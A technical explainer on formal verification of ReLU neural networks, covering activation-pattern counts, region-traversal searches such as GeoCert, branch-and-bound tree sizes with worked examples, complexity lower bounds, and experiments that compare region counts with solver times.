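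Every first-layer pattern in the box extends to at least one pattern of the full network, so the first-layer count is a lower bound for the full network's count. How many patterns the later layers add is harder to predict. Within each first-layer region, the later layers' surfaces are flat and the same kind of calculation applies, but their weights on the pixels are correlated because they are combinations of the first layer's weights. Later layers can also contain falsely unstable neurons, which raise the upper bound on the number of patterns without adding any.

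### How many regions lie between a digit and the nearest mistake

The best-known counts around images come from GeoCert, an algorithm that Jordan and colleagues designed to find the distance from an image to the nearest input with a different label. It is a form of region traversal that visits regions in order of distance:

1. Start in the region that contains the image and compute the distance to each of its sides.
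2. Put the sides in a queue, nearest first.
3. Take the nearest side from the queue. If it lies on the decision boundary, stop, because its distance is the answer.
4. Otherwise, enter the region behind it, add that region's sides to the queue and return to step 3.

A second version of the algorithm uses a limit on how fast the network's output can change to identify regions that must still be far from the decision boundary, and postpones them. It visits fewer regions and returns the same answer.

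Jordan and colleagues tested two small MNIST networks, one with hidden layers of 10, 50 and 10 neurons and one with two layers of 20. These are the average numbers of regions that GeoCert explored, over 50 random images:

| Task | Network | Ordered by distance | With the output limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling 1s from 7s | 70 neurons | 5.1 | 4.2 |
| Telling 1s from 7s | 40 neurons | 25.6 | 15.3 |
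| All ten digits | 70 neurons | 17.1 | 9.7 |
| All ten digits | 40 neurons | 90.3 | 27.5 |

The search stops at a different distance for each image, so these are not counts for boxes of a fixed size. But the version that orders regions purely by distance has to examine every region closer than the nearest decision boundary, so its figures are close to full pattern counts for the largest neighbourhood in which the label stays the same. For the 70-neuron network on 1s and 7s, with distance measured as the largest change to any pixel, this neighbourhood has an average half-width of 0.19 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, which is not especially small.

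Most of the difference between five regions and 2^70 comes from neurons that never switch. Unless two neurons share a surface, each neuron that switches adds at least one region, so an average of 5.1 regions means that only about four neurons switched on average. Four neurons allow at most 16 combinations. The counts therefore reflect how few neurons were close to switching more than the share of combinations that occur.

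The networks were also favourable cases, because the weight penalty during training pushed many weights towards zero, and the first layer of the 70-neuron network has only ten neurons, which limits the later layers to ten dimensions. That bottleneck may be why the larger network has fewer regions than the smaller one.

Jordan and colleagues also expanded the neighbourhood around several images until it covered every possible image with pixel values between 0 and 1. For the 70-neuron network on 1s and 7s, they report a maximum of 73 regions, a figure they read from a plot and describe as a very loose upper bound on the number a search could encounter. If that figure is right, this network has very few patterns anywhere in the space of images, and its low count around individual digits is due more to the network than to the size of the neighbourhood.

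Lim, Urtasun and Yumer (2020), in *Hierarchical Verification for Adversarial Robustness*, ran GeoCert on a wider range of networks, all trained to tell 1s from 7s. They searched up to a half-width of 0.3 and reported the number of convex optimization problems that GeoCert solved, averaged over 100 images. GeoCert solves at least one such problem in each region it visits, so these figures are upper limits on the number of regions visited:

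| Hidden layers | 20 neurons per layer | 30 per layer | 50 per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 488 | 92 | 1,740 |
| 3 | 3,298 | 867 | 1,567 |
| 4 | 275 | 18 | 815 |
| 5 | 82 | 393 | not tested |

Some searches hit the 30-minute time limit, including at least one on the network with three layers of 50, so the larger figures may be too low. The figures show no clear trend with width or depth. GeoCert needed only 18 problems per image on the network with four layers of 30 neurons, but 3,298 on the one with three layers of 20. Each entry describes a single trained network, so part of the variation could be due to chance in training. Still, architecture alone is evidently a poor guide to how many regions surround a digit.

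Lim and colleagues' method, LayerCert, traverses the layers one at a time and discards a first-layer region, with everything inside it, if a quick bound shows it contains no decision boundary. For three layers of 20 neurons, this reduced the average number of problems from 3,298 to 613. The box contains the same number of patterns for both methods, but LayerCert does not have to visit them all.

### Counts over the whole pixel cube

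Serra and colleagues counted every region in the pixel cube for the 22-neuron digit networks on which Serra and Ramalingam later tested their refined bound. They trained ten networks for each way of dividing the neurons between the two hidden layers. They encoded each network exactly, with a 0-or-1 variable for whether each neuron is on, and used an optimization solver to list every assignment of these variables that some image satisfies. A neuron whose pre-activation is exactly zero fits either value, which could make the solver count the same region twice. To prevent this, they maximized the smallest output among the "on" neurons and counted only assignments where that output is positive.

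They published the counts as plots. A later plot by Serra and Ramalingam, which leaves out networks with very narrow layers, has axis marks at 2^15, 2^20 and 2^25, so the counts appear to range from tens of thousands to millions or tens of millions. The maximum is 2^22 for the hidden neurons alone, or 2^32 if the ten output units also count as ReLUs. Either way, the exponent of the count is roughly half the maximum exponent or more. For the ACAS Xu box with 484,555 patterns, the exponent is 19 out of a maximum of 300.

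So a network with many inputs can realize a substantial share of its combinations when the box is large. This fits the estimate above, since a large box makes every cᵢ small. It also agrees with the average share of 17% for random networks with two layers of ten neurons. But the pixel cube is much larger than a typical verification box, so these counts do not establish how many patterns a small box contains.

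Even at this size, counting could take days on a machine with 40 processors. The median time was half a second with one neuron in the first layer and 21 in the second, about nine hours with 11 in each, and nearly three days with 19 in the first and 3 in the second.

Serra and Ramalingam found a faster way to obtain a lower bound. They add random parity constraints to the encoding, each requiring an odd number of a few randomly chosen neurons to be "on". Each constraint removes about half of the remaining patterns. If some pattern usually survives r constraints, the network probably has more than 2^(r−1) patterns, and repeating the test makes this more certain. On networks with many regions, this was orders of magnitude faster than exact counting and gave bounds of a similar order of magnitude to the true counts. Unlike random sampling of images, it can find patterns that occupy a tiny part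 of the box. But the solver still has to search for a surviving pattern each time, which is hard in large networks. The published tests cover only the networks with 22 hidden neurons.

### What timeouts reveal

For larger networks, the only evidence is whether a search finishes. Fromherz, Fredrikson and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Geometric Projections for Local Robustness Certification*, replaced GeoCert's optimization problems with a simple distance formula that a graphics processor can evaluate for many regions at once. They tested 100 images per network, with two minutes for each. The neighbourhood was a ball in which the squared pixel changes add up to at most 0.25², or 0.1² for the last network in the table:

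| Network | Training | Median time | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 layers of 20 | robustness | 0.012 s | 1 |
| MNIST, 6 layers of 20 | robustness | 0.174 s | 7 |
| MNIST, 9 layers of 20 | robustness | 7.4 s | 37 |
| MNIST, 3 layers of 40 | robustness | 6.7 s | 37 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 4 layers of 200 | robustness and easy verification | 0.025 s | 1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 20 layers of 100 | robustness and easy verification | 0.057 s | 0 |
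| CIFAR-10, convolutional | robustness and easy verification | 0.058 s | 0 |

(Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing, and CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs in ten categories.)

A timeout does not necessarily mean that the ball contains many patterns, because the search can also visit patterns that no input in the ball produces. The algorithm treats each switching surface as an infinite hyperplane when it measures distance, and it does not check that the region behind the surface exists. Each first-layer neuron has the same hyperplane in every region, so if n of these hyperplanes pass through the ball, the search can reach all 2^n combinations of their activations, including those that never occur.

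GeoCert visits only regions that exist, and it timed out on 80 of the 100 images for the network with nine layers of 20 neurons and on 73 for the network with three layers of 40. But it is slow. Lim and colleagues' version solved about 16 problems per second on three layers of 20 neurons, and at that rate it would solve fewer than 2,000 in two minutes. A timeout may therefore mean only that there are more than a few hundred regions.

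The successful searches are more informative because they show that training can make the pattern count around an image small even in a large network, mainly by reducing the number of unstable neurons. The 20-layer Fashion-MNIST network has 2,000 neurons, yet the search finished on every image. Its training penalized switching surfaces near the training images, and the convolutional network's training rewarded neuron stability under small input changes. When an exhaustive search finishes in a fraction of a second, only a few surfaces can be close to the image.

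That can reduce accuracy. The search proved that the convolutional network's label was constant around 86 of the 100 images, but the label was correct for only 27 of those 86.

A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no exact pattern count for a verification box around an image. The most recent exact counts, by Qi and colleagues, go up to only three inputs, and enumeration with three took substantially more computation than with two. We therefore have no measurement to check the estimate of 2^42 patterns for 100 unstable neurons.

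## How does the pattern count relate to the size of a branch-and-bound tree?

A branch-and-bound tree can have fewer or more leaves than the number of patterns the region realizes. The two numbers are equal if the verifier keeps splitting until every leaf contains exactly one realized pattern. The tree is smaller if one relaxation proves the property for many patterns at once, and it can be larger if the verifier creates branches for activation combinations that no input produces. For a fixed number of inputs and layers, listing all the patterns takes polynomial time, and no algorithm is likely to be much faster in the worst case.

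### Trees with one leaf per pattern

Path enumeration can be seen as a branch-and-bound tree that splits neurons in layer order and only where both signs occur. When enumeration runs to the end, the tree has exactly one leaf per pattern, or R(B) leaves. A binary tree with N leaves has 2N − 1 nodes in total (Dey, Dubey and Molinaro, 2021, *Lower Bounds on the Size of General Branch-and-Bound Trees*), so this one has 2R(B) − 1.

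The earlier four-neuron network has 8 patterns, so its tree has 7 splits and 15 nodes. The ACAS Xu box has 484,555 patterns, so its tree has 969,109 nodes. Swisa and Katz describe each leaf of a splitting tree as an activation pattern, but that is true only when the tree has one leaf per pattern, as these do.

When the verifier splits neurons in layer order, each sign test takes at most two linear programs. If it splits a third-layer neuron first, the inputs in each half can form a non-convex set, and testing the signs of other neurons over that set can be NP-hard.

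If a verifier recognizes every empty branch immediately, its tree has at most (n + 1) × R(B) leaves, whatever order it splits in. Each empty leaf then has a sibling that contains at least one realized pattern. The path from the root to a leaf has at most n splits, so there are at most n empty leaves for each non-empty one. A tree can exceed this limit only if the verifier splits empty branches.

### Three neurons and four tree sizes

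A small example shows how much the tree can vary while the network, the box and the property stay the same. Let x₁ and x₂ range from −1 to 1, and let

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂).

The task is to prove that y is at most 0, which is true because the positive part of a sum never exceeds the sum of the positive parts. The three switching surfaces are lines through the origin, so they divide the box into six regions, and R(B) = 6, out of 8 possible combinations.

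At the root, x₁ + x₂ ranges from −2 to 2, and the triangle relaxation allows ReLU(x₁ + x₂) to be as large as (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1. At the origin, the relaxed value can therefore be 1 while the other two terms are 0. The upper bound on y is 1, which is too high, so the verifier has to split. The number of leaves then depends on where it starts:

| Order of splits | Leaves |
|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| x₁, then x₁ + x₂ | 4 |
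| x₁, then x₂, then x₁ + x₂ where necessary | 6 |
| The same, without updating bounds after a split | 8 |

If the verifier splits on x₁ + x₂ first, both halves close immediately. In the "on" half, y equals x₁ + x₂ − ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂), and the relaxation includes ReLU(x₁) ≥ x₁ and ReLU(x₂) ≥ x₂, so y ≤ 0. In the "off" half, y is minus the sum of two nonnegative numbers, so again y ≤ 0. Each leaf covers three realized patterns, which the verifier does not need to identify.

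Splitting x₁ first lowers the bound only from 1 to 2/3 in each half. If the verifier splits x₂ next, two of the four subproblems close, because x₁ + x₂ can have only one sign when both inputs have the same sign. In the other two, the bound is still 1/2, so the verifier must also split x₁ + x₂. This tree has six leaves, one for each realized pattern.

The tree with eight leaves comes from a verifier that keeps using the range −2 to 2 for x₁ + x₂ after the first two splits. Where both inputs are positive, it still treats x₁ + x₂ as unstable, gets an upper bound of 1 and splits again. The "off" half of that split contains only the origin, which has no area. The same happens where both inputs are negative, so the verifier examines all eight combinations, including the two that do not count as realized patterns.

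Verifiers therefore usually recompute bounds during the search. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes tightening bounds after each split as a way to limit the growth of the tree. But there are many bounds to recompute, and *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2019) notes that verifiers mainly use rough estimates for the intermediate neurons and a more precise calculation for the final output.

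A sensible splitting rule would find the two-leaf tree here. Bunel and colleagues estimate how much each split would improve the bound and split the neuron with the highest estimate. Splitting x₁ + x₂ improves the bound by 1, compared with 1/3 for either of the other neurons.

### Ten copies of the example

We can build a larger network by adding up the outputs of m copies of this one, each with its own two inputs. The larger network has 3m unstable neurons, so there are 8^m combinations of active and inactive neurons. Each copy can be in any of its six regions regardless of the others, so 6^m of these combinations occur. For m = 10, that is 60,466,176 patterns out of 1,073,741,824 combinations.

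Proving that the sum is at most 0 takes 2^m leaves for m copies, or 1,024 for ten. No constraint in the relaxation links two copies, so the upper bound on the sum is the sum of the copies' upper bounds. None of these can be negative, because the origin belongs to every branch and gives y = 0, so the total is 0 only if every copy's bound is 0. An unsplit copy has a bound of 1, so the path to each leaf must include at least one split in every copy. A binary tree whose leaves all lie at least m splits below the root has at least 2^m leaves. Splitting x₁ + x₂ once in each copy achieves this minimum.

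The tree has about 59,000 times fewer leaves than there are patterns, but its size still grows exponentially with m. With a worse branching order (x₁, then x₂, then x₁ + x₂ in each copy), it would have 6^m leaves, the same as the number of patterns.

The property matters too. A split affects only one copy, so it lowers the total bound by at most 1. The bound for ten copies starts at 10, so proving that the sum is at most 5 takes at least five splits on every path. Five are also enough, which gives 32 leaves:

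| Property to prove for ten copies | Leaves in the smallest tree |
|---|---|
| Sum at most 10 | 1 |
| Sum at most 9 | 2 |
| Sum at most 5 | 32 |
| Sum at most 1 | 512 |
| Sum at most 0 | 1,024 |

The box contains 60,466,176 patterns in every row. If the property is false, the search can be even shorter. For example, trying to prove that the sum is at most −0.1 takes no splits, because the centre of the box is a counterexample.

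The 1,024 leaves also reflect the method more than the difficulty of the problem. A verifier that noticed that the copies are independent could prove each one separately with two leaves, or 20 in total. Alternatively, it could add the inequality

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) ≤ ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂)

for each copy to the relaxation and finish at the root. The triangle relaxation misses this inequality because it treats each neuron on its own.

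### How an empty branch can grow a tree of its own

In a deeper network, splitting early on a neuron in a later layer can produce an empty branch that the triangle relaxation does not detect as empty. For example, we can add a second-layer neuron with pre-activation y − 0.4 to the single copy and make the new output y + ReLU(y − 0.4). The neuron is always off because y never exceeds 0, so the network still has six patterns. But the relaxation allows y to reach 1, so the neuron appears unstable.

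Suppose the verifier splits this neuron first. The "on" half requires y to be at least 0.4, which no input achieves, so that half is empty. But a verifier prunes only what its computed bounds rule out, as *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) explains, and here the relaxation still allows y = 1 at the origin. If the verifier computes bounds only forwards, from the inputs to the output, it has to keep splitting. If it then splits on x₁, x₂ and x₁ + x₂ in that order, it needs six leaves to close the empty half and six more for the other half, so the tree has 12 leaves, twice the pattern count.

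With m copies, the effect can be much larger. A neuron that is on only if the sum of all the copies' outputs exceeds 0.4 is never on, but to show this, the relaxation must bring its upper bound on the sum below 0.4. Each copy whose bound is not yet 0 adds at least 1/2 to that upper bound, so every copy needs a split, and closing the empty branch where the neuron is on takes at least 2^m leaves.

To prove that a neuron's "on" branch is empty, a verifier must prove that the neuron's pre-activation is never positive in the current subproblem. This is another verification problem, and it can be as hard as the original one. Empty branches can therefore make up a large part of the tree, even though they add nothing to R(B).

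### Changing the order or the relaxation

Layer order produces one leaf per pattern when the verifier does not use relaxations, but it can be a bad choice when it does. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, analyse a network that computes the maximum of d inputs, each between 0 and 1. It starts with M₁ = x₁ and then repeatedly computes

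Mᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ₊₁ + ReLU(Mᵢ − xᵢ₊₁).

Each of the d − 1 comparisons uses one neuron. Each new input can be larger or smaller than the maximum so far, regardless of the earlier comparisons, so all 2^(d−1) patterns occur.

The task is to prove that the maximum of d inputs never exceeds 1. For two inputs, the triangle relaxation gives a bound of 1.5. Splitting the first neuron determines which of x₁ and x₂ is larger, and each half is then the same problem with one input fewer. The verifier can't prove the bound on either half until it has split on every remaining comparison, so the number of leaves doubles with each comparison and reaches 2^(d−1). Mao and colleagues conclude that branch and bound with single-neuron relaxations enumerates every pattern.

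This conclusion depends on their definitions, which count leaves for the worst possible order of splits and let a subproblem with a single-neuron relaxation close only when all its neurons are stable. An ordinary verifier that splits the last neuron first needs only d leaves. If that neuron is off, the output is the last input, which is at most 1, so the branch closes. If it is on, the output is the maximum of the other d − 1 inputs, and the verifier repeats the step. For 21 inputs, the tree has 21 leaves instead of 1,048,576.

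A splitting rule might not find this order. With three inputs, the bound at the root is 1.9. Splitting the first neuron gives 1.5 in both halves, while splitting the last gives 1.5 in one half and 1 in the other. A rule that scores each split only by its worse half therefore rates the two splits equally, although splitting the first neuron leads to four leaves and splitting the last leads to three.

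A tighter relaxation can remove the need to branch. For two inputs between 0 and 1, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is at most 1 − x₂. Adding x₂ to both sides shows that the maximum is at most 1, and the same argument works for every later comparison. The relaxation that Mao and colleagues use includes this inequality and proves the property with one leaf for any number of inputs. The triangle relaxation omits it because it uses only the difference x₁ − x₂, not the separate inputs. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) proves that, even for a single neuron, the error from this omission can grow in proportion to the number of inputs.

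But no such relaxation can eliminate splitting altogether. Mao and colleagues give an example with x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1. The first layer computes

u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5) and u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5),

and the output is |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which takes four more ReLUs. The first layer can produce (2, 0) and (0, 2), but never the point halfway between them, (1, 1). Any convex set that contains the first two points also contains the third, where the output would be 0. The true minimum is 1, so no relaxation that handles one layer at a time can prove that the output stays above 0.5. With splits on the first-layer neurons, three leaves are enough, half the number of realized patterns.

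Mao and colleagues extend this to relaxations that treat several layers jointly. If a relaxation jointly treats any fixed fraction of the layers below 100%, its error can be arbitrarily large, depending on the network. They also prove that, under their definitions and for the worst order, the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation never needs more leaves than a single-neuron relaxation.

A branch-and-bound tree with fewer leaves does not always take less time to process. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (Ferrari, Müller and colleagues, 2022) reports that the number of subproblems often approximates the total time spent on bounding. The number is less reliable for comparing different relaxations, because one that constrains several neurons jointly takes much longer to solve.

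### Polynomial time for a fixed number of inputs

A verifier can always list the patterns, so a limit on their number also limits the difficulty of verification. Ferlez and Shoukry (2021), in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, give explicit algorithms for two kinds of network. Both algorithms find hyperplanes that cut the input space into regions where the network is affine, list those regions, and solve linear programs in each one.

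For a network with one hidden layer, the hyperplanes are the neurons' switching surfaces. With N neurons and d inputs, the running time grows as N^(d+2) times the time to solve a linear program.

The other kind is a two-level lattice network, which computes several linear functions of the input, takes the minimum within each of several groups of them, and outputs the largest of these minima. The output can switch from one linear function to another only where the two are equal. For N linear functions, this happens on at most N(N − 1)/2 hyperplanes, regardless of the number of groups. The running time grows as N^(2d+3), again multiplied by the time for a linear program.

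Ferlez and Shoukry stress that these results measure difficulty against the size of the network, not the complexity of the function. A lattice network must contain every linear function that appears in its output. Telgarsky's twenty-layer mirror map needs 40 ReLUs, but a lattice network for the same map would need more than a million linear functions.

*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) analyses an algorithm for deep networks in general that lists the regions layer by layer and then solves linear programs in each one. With L hidden layers of at most w neurons, the running time is w^(Ld) times a polynomial in the size of the network's description, so it is polynomial when L and d are both fixed.

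For an ACAS Xu network, the first factor is 50^30, or about 9 × 10^50, but the running time depends on how many regions exist.

### The number of inputs has to stay in the exponent

For a network with d inputs and N neurons, an algorithm that takes, say, 2^d × N³ steps would be far better than one that takes N^d. Both are polynomial in N for fixed d, but with ten inputs and 1,000 neurons the first takes about 10^12 steps and the second 10^30. Froese and colleagues showed that verification almost certainly has no algorithm of the first type, even for one hidden layer, which had been an open problem.

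Their proof turns a hard graph problem into a verification problem. Each node of a graph has one of k colours, and the question is whether the graph contains k nodes, one of each colour, that are all connected to one another. The best known algorithms take time that grows roughly as the number of nodes raised to a power proportional to k. The network has only k inputs, one per colour, and works like this:

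1. Give every node a whole number as its label, chosen so that no two pairs of nodes have the same sum. The labels 1, 2, 4 and 8 are an example.
2. For each colour, add a function of that colour's input that has a narrow spike of height 1 at the label of each node and is 0 elsewhere.
3. For each edge, add a function that has a narrow ridge of height 1 where the two inputs for its colours add up to the sum of its nodes' labels.
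4. Output the total of all these functions.

Suppose nodes 1 and 2 are red, nodes 4 and 8 are blue, and the only edge connects 2 and 4. The edge's ridge lies along x₁ + x₂ = 6, and no other pair of red and blue labels has this sum. At the input (2, 4), the two spikes and the ridge each have height 1, so the output is 3. Without the edge, the output would never exceed 2.

With k colours, the output reaches k + k(k − 1)/2 if the graph contains the required group of nodes, and otherwise stays at least 1 below that. A verifier that could decide whether the output exceeds a threshold between those two values would therefore solve the graph problem. Each spike or ridge takes three ReLUs, so the network is small.

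The conclusion depends on the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption that 3-SAT (deciding whether a certain type of logical formula can be true) takes time exponential in the number of variables. If the hypothesis holds, the exponent in any verification algorithm's running time must grow at least in proportion to d. Listing the regions is then essentially optimal in the worst case for a fixed number of layers.

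Depth has a similar effect. Froese and colleagues prove that verification is NP-hard even with a single input if the number of layers is unlimited. They encode many choices in one number, as 352 can encode the choices 3, 5 and 2. The first layers each extract one digit, and the later layers check whether the choices satisfy a logical formula. If the number of inputs is fixed, the exponent has to grow in proportion to the number of layers.

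Some questions about a network are much easier than its pattern count suggests. For a network with one input and any number of layers, Froese and colleagues can decide in polynomial time whether the output takes every real value. They set all the biases to zero and evaluate the network at 1 and −1, which works even if the original network has exponentially many patterns. For a network with one hidden layer and input dimension d, an algorithm can decide whether two different inputs ever give the same output in (d + 1)^d times polynomial time, so the exponent on the network's size does not depend on d.

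### How large must some trees be?

Hardness results also imply that, even with the best possible order of splits, no polynomial limits the size of the smallest tree for every network unless the complexity classes NP and coNP are equal, which most researchers consider very unlikely. Finding a counterexample is NP-complete, and a finished tree is a proof that none exists, which another program can check leaf by leaf. If every true property had a tree of polynomial size, NP and coNP would therefore be equal. This holds for any relaxation whose bounds can be checked in polynomial time.

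The m-copy example gives an exponential lower bound without that assumption, but only for the triangle relaxation. With n = 3m neurons, every tree that proves the sum is at most 0 has at least 2^(n/3) leaves, but adding one inequality per copy reduces the tree to a single leaf.

Stronger lower bounds exist for integer programming, the general problem of optimizing a linear function when some variables must be whole numbers. Dey and colleagues prove one for an n-dimensional cube with all its corners cut off. The corners are the only points of the cube whose coordinates are all whole numbers, so no whole-number solution remains. To prove this by branch-and-bound, every leaf of the tree must be empty. If the conditions at some leaf allowed two corners, they would also allow the point halfway between them, which is still in the cut cube, so the leaf would not be empty. Each leaf can therefore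 cover at most one of the 2^n corners, so the tree needs at least 2^n leaves.

This argument holds even if the solver can branch on whole-number combinations of several variables. Fixing one ReLU on or off corresponds to branching on a single 0-or-1 variable, which is more restrictive. Dey and colleagues mention older examples by Jeroslow and Chvátal that more general branching solves with small trees, but for which every tree that branches on one variable at a time has exponential size.

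But none of these examples is a neural network. Describing the cut cube takes 2^n inequalities, while the usual encoding of a network needs only a few per neuron. So the argument does not apply directly to networks, but it shows that the difficulty can come from branch and bound itself rather than from a poor choice of splits.

Large trees need not depend on unusual coincidences, such as three switching surfaces meeting at one point, that a little noise in the weights would remove. Dey and colleagues show that the cut cube still needs an exponentially large tree, with high probability, after random noise is added to its coefficients. The m-copy example is also robust if the property has some slack. Proving that the sum is at most m/10 takes at least 2^(0.9m) leaves, and sufficiently small changes to the weights alter each copy's bounds only slightly, so the number of leaves still grows exponentially.

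*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) proves a related result for neural networks and all complete verifiers. The proof turns a logical formula into a network with one hidden layer, four ReLUs per clause, and one extra neuron. The network's maximum over the box is exactly one third of the largest number of clauses that can be true together.

It is NP-hard to distinguish formulas whose clauses can all be true at once from formulas in which every assignment makes at least 10% of the clauses false. The maximum output is m/3 in the first case and at most 0.3m in the second, so a threshold halfway between them leaves a margin of m/60 on either side. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 2^(−11), about 0.0005, to every weight and bias shifts the output by an amount that is also proportional to m. This shift is usually smaller than the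 margin, and the probability that the noise changes the correct answer is at most e^(−m/8).

If a complete verifier had polynomial expected running time on every such network after the noise, it would give a fast randomized algorithm for all NP problems, which is considered very unlikely. The result directly limits only running time, but if a branch-and-bound verifier spends polynomial time on each node, its trees can't all be of polynomial size on average either. As in the m-copy example with slack, the hard properties here hold by a margin that grows with the network.

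## Does the pattern count predict solving time?

The pattern count predicts the running time of a program that enumerates patterns fairly well, but it is a poor guide to branch-and-bound solving time, which can change several-fold while the count stays the same. Solving time also depends on the tightness of the relaxation, the number of unstable neurons and the distance between the network's outputs and the unsafe set, and most changes to a network alter several of these at once.

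### Region counts and solving times for the same networks

Plate, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks*, measured region counts, stable neurons and solving times together. They trained networks to imitate three standard optimization test functions (Peaks, Ackley's function and Himmelblau's function), each with two inputs and several local minima. The networks had 1 to 10 hidden layers of 25 or 50 neurons. Training used one of six L1 penalties, from zero to 10^−3. This penalty adds a multiple of the weights' absolute values to the training loss, which pushes many weights towards zero. The activation function was either the ordinary ReLU or a "clipped" ReLU with a maximum output of 2 or 5. They trained one network for each combination of these choices, 1,080 in total.

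The task was to find the smallest output over a square of inputs. The commercial optimizer Gurobi ran for up to 300 seconds on each problem, using the 0-or-1 encoding. Minimizing the output amounts to proving the strongest true lower bound, so it resembles verifying a property with no slack.

Plate and colleagues counted regions by traversal, computing the corners of each one. They counted only regions that overlap the square, so for the ordinary ReLU networks the count is R(B). They also checked for two neurons switching at the same side of a region, which would have made the count wrong, and found none.

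For the Peaks function, Plate and colleagues trained another 240 networks with dropout, which turns off a random 10% or 20% of the neurons at each training step. The network then has to spread its calculations over more neurons, and they expected this redundancy to make optimization harder.

The table compares networks or encodings that differ only in the change listed. All figures except those for stable neurons are average ratios to the unchanged version, so 0.5 means half as much.

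| Change | Regions | Width of neuron bounds | Stable neurons (percentage points) | Solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty 10^−7 | 0.996 | 0.261 | +21.3 | 0.280 |
| L1 penalty 10^−6 | 1.089 | 0.133 | +14.6 | 0.208 |
| L1 penalty 10^−5 | 0.817 | 0.052 | +12.2 | 0.109 |
| L1 penalty 10^−4 | 0.463 | 0.024 | +21.6 | 0.059 |
| L1 penalty 10^−3 | 0.283 | 0.009 | +37.9 | 0.028 |
| Dropout 10% | 4.098 | 12.761 | −20.4 | 5.825 |
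| Dropout 20% | 3.513 | 15.403 | −21.0 | 4.845 |
| Bound tightening | 1 | 0.541 | +5.5 | 0.570 |
| Rescaling | 1 | 0.388 | 0 | 0.936 |
| Rescaling and bound tightening | 1 | 0.160 | +7.2 | 0.467 |

The second and last columns don't match, so solving time is not proportional to the number of regions. A penalty of 10^−5 removes 18% of the regions but 89% of the solving time. A penalty of 10^−6 increases the number of regions by 9%, yet it cuts solving time to about a fifth.

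Bound tightening gives the cleanest comparison because it doesn't change the network. It minimizes and maximizes each neuron's pre-activation over the relaxation, which takes two linear programs per neuron, and gives the solver the improved bounds. All the regions remain, but solving time falls by 43%. The solver has a tighter relaxation and fewer neurons to branch on. Even so, it finished only one more problem within the time limit, 912 of 1,080 instead of 911.

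### Why narrower bounds are not enough

Rescaling narrows the bounds much more than tightening does, but saves hardly any time. It multiplies a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive factor c and divides its outgoing weights by c. This doesn't change the network's output, because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive c. Plate and colleagues chose the factors to minimize the sum of the absolute values of the weights and biases.

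The small effect makes sense, because multiplying a neuron's pre-activation by c also multiplies its triangle relaxation by c, and the next layer divides by c again. The relaxation's bound on the output does not change, so the narrower bounds inside the network are largely a change of units. The relevant quantity is the error that reaches the output, which the average width of the neurons' bounds does not measure.

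Combining rescaling with tightening gave a better result than tightening alone (0.467 against 0.570), but the difference may come from the choice of networks. The combination was tried only on the 360 ordinary ReLU networks, while the figure for tightening alone includes 720 clipped ones, where tightening is less effective. Apart from rounding, rescaling should not affect which neurons tightening can prove stable.

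### What the experiment cannot separate

We can't tell from the dropout and L1 averages how much of the changes in solving time comes from the number of regions, because neuron bounds and stability changed too. The dropout networks had about four times as many regions and took five or six times as long to solve, but their neuron bounds were also at least 12 times as wide, and their share of stable neurons was about 20 percentage points lower. The strongest L1 penalty cut the number of regions by 72%, while also making many more neurons stable and shrinking the neuron bounds to less than 1% of their original width.

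Strong penalties also made the networks less accurate, especially on Ackley's function, which has many small ripples. Part of the speed-up may therefore come from the networks computing a simpler function. Moderate penalties did not reduce accuracy and sometimes improved it on new data.

The time ratios include only pairs in which the solver finished both problems. Without a penalty, it finished 151 of 360 problems (180 networks, each with ordinary and tightened bounds). With a penalty of 10^−4, it finished 358. Most of the hardest unpenalized networks are therefore missing from the comparison, so the penalty probably reduces solving time by more than the table shows. Dropout probably also increases solving time by more than the table shows, because the solver finished 146 of 240 problems with 10% dropout and 217 without. The region ratios include pairs whether or not the solver finished,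 so the two columns average over different sets of networks.

A two-input network can be slow to solve without having a huge number of patterns. Gurobi could not finish any unpenalized network with more than four layers of 50 neurons, and on Ackley's function it failed at three layers. For five layers of 50, the random-network estimate N²/2 gives 31,250 regions, although trained networks may have more. Enumerating 31,250 regions would take about 42 seconds at the rate of Bak and colleagues' single-threaded ACAS Xu run.

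Enumerating the regions would also solve the problem. The output is affine in each region, so its minimum in each region is at a corner, and Plate and colleagues' counting method already finds the corners. For networks like these, a low pattern count guarantees that an easy method exists, but not that a branch-and-bound solver will be fast.

Their experiment covers only exact minimization over a square, so it is limited evidence about verification. The same networks might be much easier to verify against a property with plenty of slack.

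### One box, two properties

The ACAS Xu benchmarks make it possible to change the property while keeping the network and its patterns the same, because properties 1 and 2 share an input box. Bak and colleagues timed their enumeration program on 12 threads of a laptop, alongside Neurify, a tool that bounds the outputs with a relaxation and splits the problem where the bounds are too loose. Six networks satisfy both properties:

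| Network | Enumeration, property 1 | Enumeration, property 2 | Neurify, property 1 | Neurify, property 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-1 | 10 s | 10 s | 0.1 s | 0.6 s |
| 1-7 | 17 s | 17 s | 0.1 s | 6 s |
| 1-8 | 27 s | 27 s | 0.1 s | 23 s |
| 1-9 | 29 s | 29 s | 0.1 s | 11 s |
| 3-3 | 84 s | 83 s | 1 s | over 600 s |
| 4-2 | 124 s | 125 s | 3 s | over 600 s |

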